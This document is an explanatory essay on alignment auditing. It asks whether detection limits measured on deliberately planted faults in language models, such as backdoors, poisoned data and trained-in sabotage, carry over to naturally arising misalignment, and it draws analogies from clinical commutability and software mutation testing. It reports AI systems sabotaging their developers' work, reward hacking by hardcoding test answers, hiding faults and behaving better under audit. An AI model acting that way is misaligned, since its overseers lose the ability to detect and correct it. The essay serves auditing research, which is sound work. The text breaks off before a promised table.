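# Whether the strength scales of planted signals correspond to naturally arising misalignment

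## What is a planted signal, and what does it mean to give it a strength?

Alignment auditing means examining an AI model for goals and habits that its developers did not intend, such as deception, sabotage, cheating on tasks, or loyalty to a hidden party. An auditor may question the model, put it into simulated situations, or read its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To test whether these methods work, researchers deliberately train a fault into an ordinary language model and see whether the method finds it. The trained-in behaviour, goal or false belief is called a *planted signal*, or implant. The model that carries it is called a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists use as stand-ins for animals that are harder to study.

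In many of these experiments, researchers plant the same fault at different strengths, for instance by mixing more or fewer bad examples into the training data, and record the weakest version that the method still catches. The faults that worry people most arise from ordinary training without anyone intending them (*naturally arising misalignment*), so nobody sets their strength. Researchers have not settled whether a detection limit measured on planted faults also applies to natural ones. This matters because developers already cite tests on planted faults as evidence about the models they release.

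### Why plant a fault at all?

If an auditor runs a tool on a new model and finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of fault that the tool can't detect. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by running the tool on a model known to have that kind of fault.

A plausible detection rule can miss most planted effects. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of activation-steering audits (steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour), tested a rule on 24 constructed cases, 18 with a planted effect and 6 without. The rule caught 6 of the 18. A revised rule caught all 18 and raised no false alarms on the other 6, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the study tested it on the same cases that had exposed the first rule's failure. On models whose contents nobody knew, people could easily have mistaken the first rule's misses for evidence that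 no effect was present.

Some researchers continue an experiment only if the planted model shows a strong enough signal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly bad data. The plan, set in advance, was to pay for further training only if an already published model organism gave at least 15 percent misaligned responses under the study's scoring. It gave 24 percent. The unmodified base model gave none in 400 responses, so the scoring had a baseline of zero.

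Anthropic had been citing its pre-release audits as evidence that its Claude models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked how reliable such audits were. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and included two benign versions for comparison. A human auditor working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs, so an audit that relied on its summaries would have done much worse.

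### How researchers plant a fault, and how one arises without them

Researchers make most implants by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The type of data varies. In *transcript distillation*, the data are chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, a suite of 56 planted models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 transcripts per behaviour. In 3,000 of them, another model acted out the behaviour as instructed. The other 3,000 were ordinary conversations, included so that the trained model would behave normally on most inputs.

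*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on descriptions of the behaviour instead of demonstrations. For the same suite, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model with an invented name had shown the fault. After training on these documents, a model told to act under that name behaves as described. A less common method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

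Any of these routes can make the fault conditional. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) divides each implant into a *trigger*, the context that brings it out, and a *reaction*, the behaviour itself. One of the paper's models mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. An implant that stays hidden until a chosen phrase or situation appears is a *backdoor*.

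*Reward hacking* does not require such a dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For example, if the task is to write a program and the check is a handful of tests, a model can pass by writing the expected answers into the code without solving the problem. The tests don't distinguish this cheating from the working program the developers wanted, so training rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat again.

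Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, puts a backdoor from poisoned data and a learned habit of hardcoding tests in the same category, because in both cases the training data directly encourage the behaviour that later appears. The two differ in how much is known about the cause. Whoever plants a backdoor has the list of poisoned examples. Anthropic screened its training environments for exploitable checks and fixed many problems, but it missed some environments, saw some reward hacking during training, and has not quantified how well the screening works. The assessment also lists routes to misalignment in which no single training example looks wrong, such as accidental generalisation from data that are unbalanced only in aggregate, and for these it is hard to say what one would count.

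### Dose, behaviour rate and detectability

Calling a planted signal "weak" can mean that the researchers put little of it into the model, that the model seldom misbehaves, or that a method has trouble detecting the signal. People conflate these meanings, but a signal can be weak in one sense and not in another.

The *dose* is whatever the experimenter sets when planting: the *poison rate* (the share of training examples that carry the behaviour), the number of training steps, the design of the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use a dial that works after training is over. They blend the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

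$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

The formula gives the original model at $q=0$ and the full implant at $q=1$. Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve the model's general abilities, but it also yields a graded series of implants from a single training run.

The *behaviour rate* is the share of responses, on a stated set of prompts, that show the behaviour. In notation close to that of Wang and colleagues,

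$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{trigger}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \in Y(x)\}\big]$$

A planted signal's strength can be measured by giving the model $M$ prompts that contain the trigger and recording the fraction of its answers that fall in $Y(x)$, the set of answers to prompt $x$ that count as the behaviour. A model that misbehaves all the time would also score high, so Wang and colleagues take the same measurement on prompts without the trigger. A well-made backdoor scores high with the trigger and low without it. Across the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, the reaction appeared in only 0.14 percent of responses on average when the trigger was absent.

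A behaviour rate depends on the prompts and the scoring as well as on the model. Sheshadri and colleagues generate 50 scenarios designed to bring out a behaviour, have an AI classifier score each response from 0 to 10, and count scores of 5 or more as showing the behaviour. The same model could have had a quite different rate if they had set the threshold at 8 or taken their scenarios from everyday use.

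*Detectability* is how easily a particular method finds the implant. For methods that read a model's internals, that depends on the trace the planting left in the activations. Wang and colleagues measure one version of detectability without requiring the model to misbehave. They run the planted model and the original on 10,000 passages of web text, average the difference in activations at the middle layer for each of the first five word positions, and translate each average difference into 20 candidate words. They then use an AI judge to determine what fraction of the words relate to the planted objective.

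Experiments show the three coming apart. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a fourfold cut in the poison rate left the behaviour rate between 55.5 and 64.5 percent throughout. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports on 108 models that researchers had poisoned through their instruction data. The attack succeeded in only 53 of them. The detection method named the right task for 56 models, and 45 of those were among the 53. It therefore missed 8 models in which the attack had worked and caught 11 in which, by the study's criterion, it had not. (Success is a yes-or-no matter here, so some of those 11 may well show the behaviour a little.)

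Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until models trained in different ways showed the same quirk about equally often. With few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. The models needed different doses of training to reach similar rates, and the quirk's detectability still varied a great deal between them.

### Reading a detection limit off a graded series

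A *detection limit* is the lowest strength at which a method finds the signal with a stated probability, at a stated false-positive rate. For example, suppose the makers of an invented tool run it on twenty clean models and set the alarm threshold so that it flags one of them, a false-positive rate of 5 percent. They then run the tool with the same threshold on twenty planted models at each of four poison rates.

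| Poison rate | Models flagged, out of 20 | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean models) | 1 | 5% (false positives) |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 1% | 8 | 40% |
| 5% | 17 | 85% |
| 10% | 19 | 95% |

If the makers require 80 percent detection, the limit is 5 percent poison, the lowest tested rate at which the tool meets that requirement. If they require 95 percent, the limit is 10 percent poison. At 0.1 percent, the tool flags one model, no more than it flags among the clean ones, so that hit isn't evidence of detection. The claim that the tool "finds implants at 1 percent poison" would be true for only eight of the twenty models. Twenty models is also a small sample. The 17 hits at 5 percent poison are compatible with a true detection probability from about 62 to 97 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), so even the 5 percent limit is uncertain.

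The limit has to be reported with the false-positive rate because lowering the alarm threshold catches weaker implants but also flags more clean models. This improves the limit without improving the tool. *Localize-and-Detect* shortlists suspicious tasks and then scores each one. Lengthening the shortlist from one task to three added 45 correct detections and flagged no clean models. Still longer shortlists added eight more correct detections but flagged up to three clean models.

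Auditors do not always state such a limit. In the related field of benchmark contamination, the hidden signal is test questions that leaked into a model's training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reviews methods that combine evidence over a whole dataset and reports that none of them includes a statement of how much contamination the audit had the power to detect.

### The upper-limit inference

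A detection limit is attractive mainly for what it seems to allow when a tool finds nothing:

> The tool finds implants down to strength *s*. It found nothing in this model, so any misalignment the model has is weaker than *s*.

Even at best, a negative result only lowers the probability of a fault. With 80 percent detection, the tool misses a fault at the limit one time in five. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has such a fault and a 90 percent chance that it is clean. The chance that the model has the fault and the tool misses it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The chance that the model is clean and raises no alarm is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. After a negative result, the probability of a fault falls to 0.02 / 0.875, or about 2.3 percent. This reduction is useful if the 80 percent detection rate applies to the fault that the model would actually have.

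Developers already reason this way. Treutlein and colleagues infer from the three saboteurs they caught that Anthropic's audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company. This claim covers only overt sabotage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* counts four exercises of this general kind, and the audit missed the planted model in the latest one.

*s* is also often left unspecified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of the case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, points out that Anthropic never gave even a rough sense of what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be compatible or incompatible with dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor issue, and its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment as a whole.

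With *s* filled in, the inference still assumes a good deal:

- The natural fault has a strength on the same scale. If *s* is a poison rate, there has to be something about the fault that a poison rate measures.
- The tool responds to a natural fault of strength *s* as it does to an implant of strength *s*.
- The limit does not depend on how the researchers planted the fault, or they planted it in a way that comes close enough to ordinary training.
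- The fault is of a kind that they tested. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model that only does slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes.
- The audit reached the conditions under which the fault appears. The saboteurs in their exercise also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.
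- The model does not behave better because it recognises the audit as an audit, a possibility that both METR and Treutlein and colleagues raise.
- The clean models used to set the threshold resemble the model under audit. Treutlein and colleagues' benign models showed more general misbehaviour than the Claude models on public release.
- A stronger fault is never harder to find than one at the limit. If it can be, say because a model with firmer goals also conceals them better, then a negative result excludes a middle range of strengths and leaves the top of the scale open.

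## When does a prepared sample stand in for a natural one?

Four of those assumptions concern the strength scale itself. They reduce to three conditions on *s*, whether it is a poison rate, a behaviour rate or something else:

1. A natural fault has a value of *s*. Behaviour rate passes easily, because anyone can count a model's bad responses.
2. The probability of detection rises with *s*, or at least never falls.
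3. At a given *s*, the tool's chance of finding the fault does not depend on how the fault got there.

In symbols, the third condition is

$$P(\text{detected} \mid s, \text{recipe}, \text{origin}) = P(\text{detected} \mid s)$$

A planted fault can stand in for a natural one if, at a given strength *s*, a tool's chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on the fault's history. That history includes its *recipe* (the data format, objective, data mixture and stage of training that produced it) and its *origin* (whether someone planted it). If this condition, which statisticians call conditional independence, holds, an auditor who knows *s* can read the chance of catching a natural fault off the curve for planted ones. It has to hold for each tool separately. A scale might satisfy it for an audit by conversation but fail it for a tool that reads activations.

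Researchers can test the recipe half of the condition without natural cases by planting the same fault in different ways at the same *s* and checking whether the tool does equally well. Behaviour rate fails this test, since the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues matched on it still differed widely in detectability. A scale that passed would still be unproven for natural faults, because researchers design every such recipe to instil a chosen fault, and ordinary training may differ from all of them in the same respect. To test the origin half, researchers have to run the tool on naturally arising faults.

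The upper-limit inference holds as long as natural faults are at least as easy to find as planted ones of the same strength. If they are easier to find, the limit is conservative. Some researchers deliberately make their planted faults harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that a model which freely confesses its fault is trivially easy to detect and a poor approximation of concealed misalignment, so a useful test model must not confess when asked directly. This seems right, but it establishes only that the faults in their models are harder to find than those in models that confess. It is still an open question whether they are also harder to find than natural faults.

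The second condition also needs checking. Wang and colleagues had an auditing agent try to identify the bias they had planted in each of several clinical models. When the agent had no access to a model's internals, it did better the more the model put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). Other measures were less consistent. Among models with a race bias, an interpretability tool called the J-lens revealed more of the bias in those with higher accuracy in their own domain (0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (−0.40). A measure that tracks detectability for one fault may therefore need retesting for another. All these biases were planted, so even the strong correlation doesn't show whether a bias's origin affects how detectable it is.

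### Scales that rank and scales with meaningful ratios

A scale can meet all three conditions and still only rank faults. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but a 10 is not twice as hard as a 5. Ranking is enough for the upper-limit inference. If every fault above *s* = 5 is at least as easy to find as a fault at 5, a clean result is evidence against all of them.

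Developers may want to claim more than this, for example that a tool finds implants at a tenth of the strength that would be dangerous. Such a safety margin requires a scale with meaningful ratios. A poison rate of 2 percent means twice as many bad training examples as 1 percent, but the resulting fault is not necessarily twice as severe or twice as easy to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a fourfold cut in the poison rate left the behaviour rate roughly unchanged.

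### Two recipes and one clean result

Suppose a tool's makers plant the same fault with two recipes, A and B, and require 80 percent detection at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Strength *s* | Detection, recipe A | Detection, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 8% |
| 2% | 80% | 15% |
| 5% | 95% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 80% |

The tool's detection limit is 2 percent for recipe A and 10 percent for recipe B. An auditor runs the tool on a new model and gets no alarm. The auditor is worried about a natural fault that would sit at 5 percent, assuming natural faults have a strength on this scale. The tool would miss that fault only one time in twenty if it behaves like an implant made with recipe A, but more than half the time if it behaves like one made with recipe B.

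Suppose the auditor began with a 10 percent probability that the model has this fault. The clean result lowers that to about 0.6 percent (0.005 / 0.860) if natural faults behave like A, and to about 6.6 percent (0.060 / 0.915) if they behave like B. An auditor who gives the two possibilities equal weight ends up at about 3.7 percent. For that auditor, if the model does have the fault, it is twelve times as likely to behave like B as like A, because the tool would have caught most faults that behave like A.

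The auditor could quote the worse limit, 10 percent, to be safe, but that limit covers only the tested recipes. Ordinary training might behave like a third recipe with a limit of 30 percent, and the auditor couldn't tell this from the table.

### Commutability in laboratory medicine

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem with blood. To calibrate an instrument or check its accuracy, they need large, stable batches of samples with known contents. Producers make these by pooling blood from many donors, adding substances to it, and freezing or freeze-drying it. But instruments measure a substance such as glucose indirectly, through a signal that other things in the sample can affect, so a processed sample and a patient's sample with the same amount of glucose can give different readings.

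A prepared sample can stand in for a natural one when it is *commutable*. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that the same amount of the substance then produces the same response in the reference material as in a routine sample. They stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of measurement methods. According to a 2020 podcast of the journal Clinical Chemistry, the term comes from a paper that workers at the New York State Department of Health published in January 1973.

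The standard account of how to assess it comes from a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC). Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, have the assessors collect representative patient samples and measure them, together with the prepared samples, by every method in the study. The patient samples establish how the methods normally relate to one another. The assessors then check whether the prepared samples follow the same relation. For methods *x* and *y*, the quantity of interest is

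$$d = (\ln y - \ln x)_{\text{prepared}} - \overline{(\ln y - \ln x)}_{\text{patients}}$$

The bar marks an average over patients. A prepared sample is commutable if *d* and its entire error bar lie within a margin that the assessors set beforehand.

A prepared sample should show the same relation between two methods as patient samples do, even if the methods disagree. In an example from Miller and colleagues, method *y* reads patient samples about 18 percent higher than method *x*, so a prepared sample that also reads 18 percent higher on *y* is ideal. A prepared sample that read the same on both methods would be 18 percent off the natural relation. Of the five candidate materials, three pass and two fail. When a noisier third method replaces *y*, the results for three of the five become indeterminate.

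Miller and colleagues want the margin to be based on how large an error a doctor's decision can tolerate. Under older procedures, a prepared sample passed if its result fell within the scatter of the patient results, which set a laxer standard for imprecise methods.

Auditors could do the same with two detection methods, such as a behavioural test and a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations). If natural faults with a behaviour rate of 20 percent typically scored 0.3 on the probe, while implants with the same rate scored 0.8, the implants would not be commutable for this pair of methods. A detection limit measured on them would make the probe look more sensitive to natural faults than it is.

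Using a non-commutable sample can do harm even when everyone follows the procedure. Suppose two instruments agree on patients' blood, but one of them reads a freeze-dried control sample 20 percent too low. A technician who trusts the control multiplies that instrument's results by 1.25. The instrument then reads every patient 25 percent too high, and some patients just below a treatment threshold appear to be above it. The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM, 2018) warns that such differences between devices can lead to incorrect medical decisions when doctors apply common criteria to the results. An auditor who tunes an alarm threshold on implants runs a comparable risk, because the threshold will be too high if the tool reacts more strongly to implants than to natural faults.

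How a sample is prepared strongly affects whether it can stand in for a natural one. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared three kinds of control sample on five glucose meters. Commercial controls and pooled serum were either non-commutable or gave inconclusive results on all five. Samples the researchers made from human whole blood were commutable on three or four of the five, depending on the glucose level.

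Whether a prepared sample can stand in for a natural one also depends on the test method. In *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, a study of vitamin D tests, each participating laboratory received serum from 50 individual donors and three new reference materials. All three materials were commutable for all nine mass-spectrometry methods. Among 17 methods that rely on a molecule binding to the vitamin, one material failed on three and another on seven. The study attributes these failures mainly to the methods not being selective enough, and less to the quality of the materials.

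A prepared sample that is commutable with ordinary patient samples may not be commutable with unusual ones. Miller and colleagues advise leaving out patient samples with known interfering substances or unusual molecular forms if these disturb most of the methods in the study. This is reasonable for a routine blood test, where the typical patient matters most, but an alignment auditor is often looking for an atypical model.

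The working group's more recent recommendations let producers carry over very little from one assessment to the next. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) covers new batches of a material that has already passed. Producers may not assume that a new batch behaves like the old one just because they made it in a similar way, since biological raw materials and manufacturing steps vary. A shorter test may be enough, in which each method measures the old and new batches side by side, but it must also include at least three representative patient samples or pools, partly in case the old batch has changed. Producers must always compare the new batch with one that passed the full assessment, because small, individually acceptable differences could add up if they compared each batch only with the one before.

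*Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material* (Miller, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the original assessment of a material left out a measurement method. The material's commutability must then be demonstrated separately for that method, using a method from the original assessment for comparison. By this standard, auditors would have to recheck their model organisms whenever they planted the same fault in a new base model or adopted a new detection tool.

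Full assessments are expensive, and organisers of routine quality checks distribute too many batches to assess them all. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* describes the cheaper approach of occasionally including a few unprocessed human sera in the regular scheme. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* did this for three hormones, comparing each method's error on processed and unprocessed samples. Where the errors differed by more than the criterion allowed, the study tried to separate the part of the difference due to the material from the part due to the method. Even a small number of natural samples can therefore be useful, provided that someone has established what they contain.

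### Artificial and real bugs in software testing

Software engineers have asked a related question about artificial bugs. Programmers check a program with a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. To measure how good a suite is, researchers make many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small artificial bug, such as a changed operator or a deleted statement. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite catches. Mutants have no strength scale comparable to concentration, so researchers instead ask whether a suite that catches more mutants also catches more real bugs.

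Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested this on five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code in total. To collect real bugs, they used a script to find 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They dropped changes that would not compile, that had no test that failed because of the bug and passed after the fix, or that they could not separate from unrelated edits. This left 357 bugs, each with two versions of the program that differed only by the fix. They then generated 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions.

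The first experiment compared the developers' own test suite before and after one test that exposed a given bug was added or improved. If the better suite also caught more mutants, the bug was called *coupled* to those mutants. This happened for 73 percent of the bugs. Part of the effect came from running more of the program. The better suite caught more mutants in 94 percent of comparisons where the new test reached additional code, but in only 59 percent where it didn't.

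The other 27 percent, 95 bugs, were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better rules for making mutants would have covered 32 of them. They could not think of a suitable rule for the remaining 63, about 17 percent of all bugs. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to rework it.

In their second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were better at detecting real bugs, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. To rule out the effect of running more code, they also compared suites only on mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that detected the real bug still had significantly higher scores. Mutants were a fair guide to real bugs overall, but there was a class of real bugs that no mutant resembled. A set of implants could have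 the same gap, and nobody would notice it without natural cases to compare it with.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that test suite size is a second confounder, because larger suites catch more mutants and more real bugs simply by containing more tests. They examined 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from C programs. With suites of mixed sizes, most correlations between mutation score and real-bug detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75, consistent with the earlier study. With size held constant, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Among suites of equal size, the top-scoring tenth still improved on random suites by an average of 11 percent for the Java bugs and 46 percent for the C bugs, counting only bugs with a significant improvement. For 93 of the Java bugs, there was no significant improvement.

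In auditing, effort would be the counterpart of suite size. An auditor who tries more prompts will probably find more implants and more natural faults. The two counts could therefore correlate across audits even if implants revealed little about natural faults.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) calls the mutation score a contested proxy and says that holding suite size constant has become standard advice. To illustrate how loosely the score is tied to the tests, it gives an example where the score is either 26 or 41 percent, depending on whether mutants in code the tests never run count towards the total.

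Other evidence is more favorable to mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) draws on a dataset of almost 15 million mutants and on past fixes of high-priority bugs. It concludes that if developers had used mutation testing on the changes that introduced the bugs, it would have pointed to missing tests that could have prevented them.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. Among suites from any one model, mutation score was only weakly related to real-bug detection. Across the models' average scores, the correlation was 0.86, or between about 0.70 and 0.83 with suite size fixed. The comparison across models uses 13 data points, one for each model setting, and the models wrote the tests after seeing a correct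 version of the code.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that size mattered less here because the models wrote as many tests as each piece of code seemed to need, whereas earlier researchers drew tests from a pool up to a preset number. Their result suggests a more modest use for planted faults, which might be good enough to rank auditing tools against each other but still give the wrong detection limit for each one.

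Making artificial faults look more realistic does not reliably make them better substitutes for real ones. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared four techniques for seeding bugs and found that similarity in the code does not reflect similarity in behaviour. Likewise, a model organism's transcripts may look just like natural misbehaviour while its activations are quite different.

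### A stock of verified natural cases

Both fields could answer these questions by experiment because they had natural cases available. Laboratories can collect patient samples, and for some substances a reference method measures the true amount. Software engineers had to build their collection. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) released the 357 Java bugs as a database because real bugs were hard to extract and reproduce, and researchers were commonly using artificial ones instead. The database has since grown to 854 bugs from 17 projects.

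Alignment research largely lacks anything comparable. Sheshadri and colleagues can compare tools across behaviours and training methods, but they planted the faults in all 56 of their models. Misbehaviour also arises naturally, as with the reward hacking Anthropic saw during training. To use such a case as a test, though, researchers need a saved model that still has the fault, a similar model without it, and evidence of the fault that does not come from the tool being tested. A tool would score perfectly on a collection made up only of faults it had found.

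Even a well-verified collection over-represents some faults. Just and colleagues kept 357 of 1,179 candidates, all 357 of which were bugs that developers had noticed, fixed and could trigger with an automated test. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to other bugs. A collection of naturally misaligned models would probably be more skewed, because a model that hid its fault well would be unlikely to be included.

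## Does a poison rate measure anything that a naturally misaligned model has?

Researchers can easily set and report a poison rate, but the upper-limit inference also requires that equal rates mean equally strong faults and that a natural fault has a rate at all. The first condition is easier to check because researchers can do so with implanted faults alone.

### The share of bad documents or the number of them?

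Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the effect, the team compared the perplexity of the output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

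The planting failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and increased perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, a difference of more than twentyfold. A poison rate of 0.001 percent would therefore be about 70 documents for the smallest model, probably too few to have any effect, and about 1,500 for the largest, far more than enough.

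Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. When they planted a fault in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked. Adding unrelated data to an implant's training set lowers the share of poisoned examples but not their count, so this evidence suggests that the count is the better unit.

The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool-calling fault in a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples mattered here too, and their share of the data showed no steady relation to success, but the threshold was higher. The fault never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about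 1,000. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the fault took hold.

In these runs, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the fault took hold, but not how strong it was once it had. This makes it hard to read a detection limit off a graded series. If a detector finds nothing at 500 examples and everything at 1,500, the models at 500 may have had no fault to find, even though the result looks like a limit on the detector's sensitivity.

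The way poisoned examples are spread through training also matters. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch, perhaps because a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on the bad data. They also continued training some of the poisoned models on clean data only. The trigger worked almost every time in all of these models at first, but the effect faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. In one case it fell faster than in another but still ended up higher, so which implant was more persistent depended on whether one measured the speed of the decline or the final level.

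The same dose of poison can look weak or strong depending on when in training its effect is measured. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a run in which 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned. After pretraining, the planted behaviour appeared on 0.2 percent of triggered prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts showed it. This rose to 22.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and stayed between 20 and 25 percent through DPO and reinforcement learning. This is a single run, but the pattern is plausible because many faults can't show until a model has learned to follow instructions or use tools. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without such fine-tuning.

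The outcome also depends on the model and how long it is trained, so an auditor could not predict it from the share of bad data alone. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers planted faults in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, reports no clear pattern in which faults took hold in which models. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted a planted misclassification that worked almost perfectly in smaller models, yet it was the most susceptible of all to a fault that switched off its refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds similar unevenness in *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour after training on narrowly bad data such as insecure code. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. In most cases where it occurred, stopping the training earlier avoided it while preserving over 90 percent of performance on the task.

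### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

If the effect of poison followed a known formula, researchers could correct for model size and training time and apply limits from one setting to another.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, looked for such a law in a simpler setting than backdoors. They measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after poison has entered its pretraining data. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $P$ the perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow a power law:

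$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that $a=2$ generally holds when the problem is smooth enough, but their language models did not follow it. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, drifted during training, and was larger for larger models. The reasoning behind $a=2$ is that a little poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. A well-trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the loss rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

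To see how this could happen, they solved a much simpler model exactly. It is a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The chance of an example exceeding size $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$, and a cap $\tau$ limits how much any one example can count. Raising the cap admits more of the useful extremes and also more of the poison. With the best choice of cap, the damage grows as

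$$\varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)} \;\text{ (limited data per parameter)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q} \;\text{ (ample data per parameter)}$$

A rough calculation reproduces both exponents. When data are limited, poisoned examples miss most parameters, but where one lands, there are too few clean examples to offset it. The expected squared error from poison is about $\varepsilon\tau^2$, and capping the clean data at $\tau$ adds about $\tau^{-q}$. Setting these equal gives $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. When data are ample, each parameter's estimate averages over many examples, so the poison shifts it by only about $\varepsilon\tau$. The squared error from poison is then $\varepsilon^2\tau^2$, and the squared error from capping is $\tau^{-2(q-1)}$. Setting these equal gives $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

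For $q=4$, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold with limited data and about thirtyfold with ample data.

The theory concerns general language quality, not backdoors, and gives no formula for detection. The experiments also used larger poison fractions than backdoor research does. Still, if average damage has no fixed relationship to the poison rate, a hidden fault seems unlikely to have one.

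### The limit moves with the detector

Even if the unit were perfectly stable, the detectors' different limits would still be a problem. Image classifiers give the most detailed evidence because each takes so little compute to train that researchers can train many.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, planted triggers in classifiers for small photographs. Each trigger was a mark or distortion that made the classifier put a picture in a chosen class. For each type of trigger, they used about the lowest poison rate at which it still worked roughly 90 percent of the time. They trained ten models at that rate and ran each detector five times on every model. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the chosen class.

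The lowest poison rate that worked was 0.1 percent for a small patch and 5 percent for several subtler triggers. The rate also depended on the images. A semi-transparent patch needed 0.5 percent on traffic signs, 5 percent on the small photographs and 10 percent on a third image set.

At the 0.1 percent dose of the small patch, the share of implants found ranged from 0 to 100 percent across ten detectors. The detector that found every implant also raised false alarms on 30 percent of clean models, and the one that found none raised them on 38 percent. A more useful detector found 92 percent of the implants, with false alarms on 4 percent of clean models.

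Yang and colleagues then raised the poison rate to 10 percent for four triggers that had been hard to find. The table shows the share of implants detected by an existing method and by their improved version, which suppresses each class's ordinary features so that the trigger stands out.

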